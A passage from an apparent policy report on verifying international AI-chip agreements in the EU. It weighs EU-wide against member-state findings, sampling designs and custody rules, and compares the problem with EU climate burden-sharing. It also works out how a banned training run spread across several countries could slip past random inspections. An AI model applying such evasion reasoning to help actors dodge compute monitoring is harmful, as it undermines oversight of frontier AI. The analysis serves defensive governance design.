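Companies can hide chips too, and can do it across several countries, so an address alone doesn't show which government is responsible. If a Dutch ministry secretly ran servers in a rented building near Kraków, a finding based on location would count against Poland. Article 1 of the nuclear agreement covers this case because states accept safeguards on activities within their territories, under their jurisdiction or "carried out under their control anywhere". A chip agreement would need similar wording.

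Adding up balances can't solve the problem of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of AI agreements into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as smaller facilities become dangerous. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, attributed another 1.12 million to China, and assigned the remaining 3.36 million or so to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

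Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ansari adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up. To find smaller sites, inspectors would need electricity records, building permits and whistleblowers, which in the EU would mostly come through national authorities.

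The search for hidden chips might become less important over time. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip enters the monitoring system, inspectors need to look for hidden ones only when an agreement starts. State-level findings could then be most thorough in the first years of a register, while governments are still compiling the opening inventory. This depends on the register recording nearly all imports, which nobody could assume at first.

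National security is another reason to involve each state. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Commission couldn't vouch for chips in military use. But governments could make separate statements about those chips, much as they would for nuclear material under Article 14, and the verifier wouldn't have to judge all other chips country by country.

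A single finding for the whole EU would count a Greek breach against Finland too, which would give Finland a reason to care about Greek enforcement. But Finnish officials can't inspect a warehouse in Piraeus or replace a Greek licensing office. They could press the Commission to take Greece to court, though that can take years. Finland would therefore share the blame for breaches it has little power to prevent, which seems to be the best argument for judging states separately.

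### One climate pledge, 27 limits

The EU and its member states already make a single international promise on greenhouse gases. In the Council of the European Union's *EU submission of an updated Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)* (2025), they pledged, "acting jointly", to cut net emissions by 66.25% to 72.5% from 1990 levels by 2035. They will measure progress using the EU's greenhouse gas inventory. The latest edition, the European Environment Agency's *Annual European Union greenhouse gas inventory 1990-2024 and inventory document 2026* (2026), builds on inventories that member states also send to the United Nations themselves.

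The EU's 2030 target of a 55% emissions cut applies to the bloc as a whole, so not every country has to cut by that much (Euronews, 2026). The EU divides part of the cut among its members through the Effort Sharing Regulation, which covers transport, buildings, agriculture, small industry and waste. National targets for 2030 range from 10% to 50% below 2005 levels and should together cut emissions from these sectors by 40%. A country that exceeds its allocation can buy unused allocations from another, within limits.

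*Chapter 3* of the European Commission's 2025 climate progress report shows how this works. It projected that ten member states would exceed their emissions limits in at least one year between 2021 and 2030. The other 17 would have enough spare allocations to cover the excess, with the equivalent of 125 to 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide left over. The Commission will check each state's compliance in 2027 and again in 2032.

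By November 2026 the Commission had found that nine member states were making insufficient progress, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026). It expected a cut of 38.5% in these sectors instead of 40%. The European Environment Agency's *Trends and projections* nevertheless described the EU as on track for its wider 55% target. Both statements can be true, and both figures are useful because the EU total matters for the climate and Germany's own figure matters to its taxpayers. Table.Media's *Effort sharing* (2026) reports that Germany's council of climate experts expects the country to miss its target by more than it previously thought, which could be costly for a future government.

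Under the UNFCCC's 2015 climate treaty, the *Paris Agreement*, other countries can hold both the EU and its member states to account. Article 4 requires parties that act jointly to state how much each of them may emit. Each EU member is then responsible for its own emission level "individually, and together with" the EU. The treaty omits a condition in the older Kyoto Protocol, under which members answered for their national levels only if the group missed its combined target.

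This shows that the EU can run two levels at once, but netting is much easier to defend for emissions than for chips. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a Portuguese surplus makes up for a German excess, but spare chips in Spain don't make up for chips smuggled out of Poland. The climate rules also let countries save unused allocations for later years, which would make no sense for chips because a surplus now can't make up for later thefts.

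The 2035 pledge has only a placeholder for how the EU and its members will share responsibility after 2030, because the EU hasn't yet made those rules. Governments can tolerate that gap for a few years when the target is distant. But the first count of chips could already reveal a shortage, so governments should agree on who would be responsible for it before they make a joint promise.

### A two-tier design

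A chip register could combine an EU balance with separate findings for the states that hold most of the accelerators. For example, eight states might hold 900,000 of a million, and the other 19 might share 100,000. Inspectors could take a sample of 300 in each of the eight and one more from the 19 together:

| Design | Samples | Checks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Chance of noticing that Estonia's 2,000 are gone |
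|---|---|---|---|---|
| One EU finding | 1 | 300 | 5% | 45% |
| Two tiers | 9 | 2,700 | 37% | 99.8% |
| Every state | 27 | Up to 8,100 | 75% | Practically 100% |

The two-tier design needs a third as many checks and would almost certainly detect the loss of Estonia's whole stock of 2,000 chips, because that is 2% of the smaller pool. Statisticians could reuse these checks for the EU figure if they weighted each group by its stock.

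The threshold would encourage smugglers to work in countries without a separate finding. Governments could also lower their stock just before a year-end count by encouraging companies to move servers over the border. It would be safer to use each state's highest stock in the past 12 months, measured in H100-equivalents, and to make a separate finding for any other state with a large unexplained discrepancy. This design would treat countries differently, as the American caps of 2025 did, but every state would face the same rule and could see in advance when it would apply.

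The EU balance should list missing and unexpected chips separately, and someone must be responsible for each missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that responsibility for a diverted chip should fall on the latest holder in its chain of custody, the record of who has had it. This would be stricter than current American law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server manufacturers aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. Deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't protect them from liability, though, and foreign resellers are liable for their own actions.

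A rule for governments could follow the same chain:

| Last confirmed position | Company that answers | Authority that answers |
|---|---|---|
| In an account area | The holder | The member state where the area is |
| In transit within the EU | The sender | The state of dispatch, until evidence shows where the chip disappeared |
| Taken over for defence | None | The government that took it |
| Lost in the records through the register's own mistake | None | The Commission |

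In the netting example, Poland would have to explain 6,000 missing accelerators and Spain 6,000 unexpected ones, and neither could use the other's discrepancy to cancel its own. Answering for a discrepancy should at first mean investigating it and letting inspectors in. A theft in Poland doesn't show that the Polish government broke a promise, but a refusal to open the warehouse might.

The rule is vulnerable to false receipts. If a shell company in Warsaw confirms the arrival of chips that never left Rotterdam, Poland becomes responsible for them. Poland should therefore be able to return the case by producing evidence, such as a carrier's records. A location check soon after installation would also help. Without these safeguards, governments might discourage companies from confirming deliveries promptly, which would damage the register much more than a few disputed cases would.

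### A cap, a ban or a leak

The right level also depends on what the register is for. An international agreement might cap the computing power in the EU as a whole. A chip in Poland would then count toward the cap the same as one in Spain, so the EU total would be the main finding. Countries could trade unused shares, as they trade emission allocations. Counts for each member state would be essential only if the agreement divided the cap between countries, as the American framework did.

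Even for a cap, a balance of zero could mislead. The 6,000 accelerators missing from Poland may still be running in the EU. If the extra 6,000 in Spain are different chips, the EU could have 6,000 more than its records show. A cautious verifier would keep counting the missing chips until someone proved that they had left the EU or that a recycler had destroyed them.

A ban on certain uses, such as very large training runs, is harder to check at either level. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that inspectors sample chips for saved traces of a forbidden run. It works out the smallest number of chips that a run needs:

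chips = H ÷ (a × T)

H is the total number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, and T is the number of days. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days therefore needs about 3,250 H100s.

If all 3,250 chips are in one country with 20,000 H100s, they make up about 16% of its stock, and 30 random checks have more than a 99% chance of finding one. But if a developer spread the run over four such countries, the share in each would fall to about 4%, and 30 checks in only one of them would have about a 71% chance of finding one. The paper gives the same warning about companies that each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Slow connections between distant sites make spreading a run less convenient, but they don't rule it out.

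Inspectors might also find all four parts and misunderstand them. Each part would perform only 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which might be legal on its own. Four national authorities could each correctly report that no run above the limit had taken place in their country, even though the EU as a whole had hosted one. A ban on uses therefore needs analysts who can compare sites across the EU. It also needs national authorities with the power to enter buildings, especially under a rule like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

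For a use ban, the two-tier threshold would have to be fairly low. A country with 10,000 H100s could complete the same run in about 29 days, so a threshold of 50,000 would leave out states that could break the ban by themselves.

If the aim is to stop chips from leaking to third countries, the EU's outer border matters most, and a missing accelerator is equally serious whether it left through Bulgaria or Belgium. This favours a single conclusion for the whole EU, provided that nobody offsets missing chips against unexpected ones. But national offices issue most of the EU's export licences, so a supplier would also want to know which office had let the chips through. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a shared list of restricted countries, with what would amount to a licence from an international authority. A central EU licensing office would remove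 much of the need to compare national ones.

A finding about a single member state would also be awkward for the United States to act on. If American officials stopped sales to Bulgarian companies because of a leak there, dealers elsewhere in the EU could still supply them by lorry, the same gap that would have weakened the Polish cap. It would make more sense for the Commission to send inspectors to Bulgaria and check its export licences until the leak stopped.
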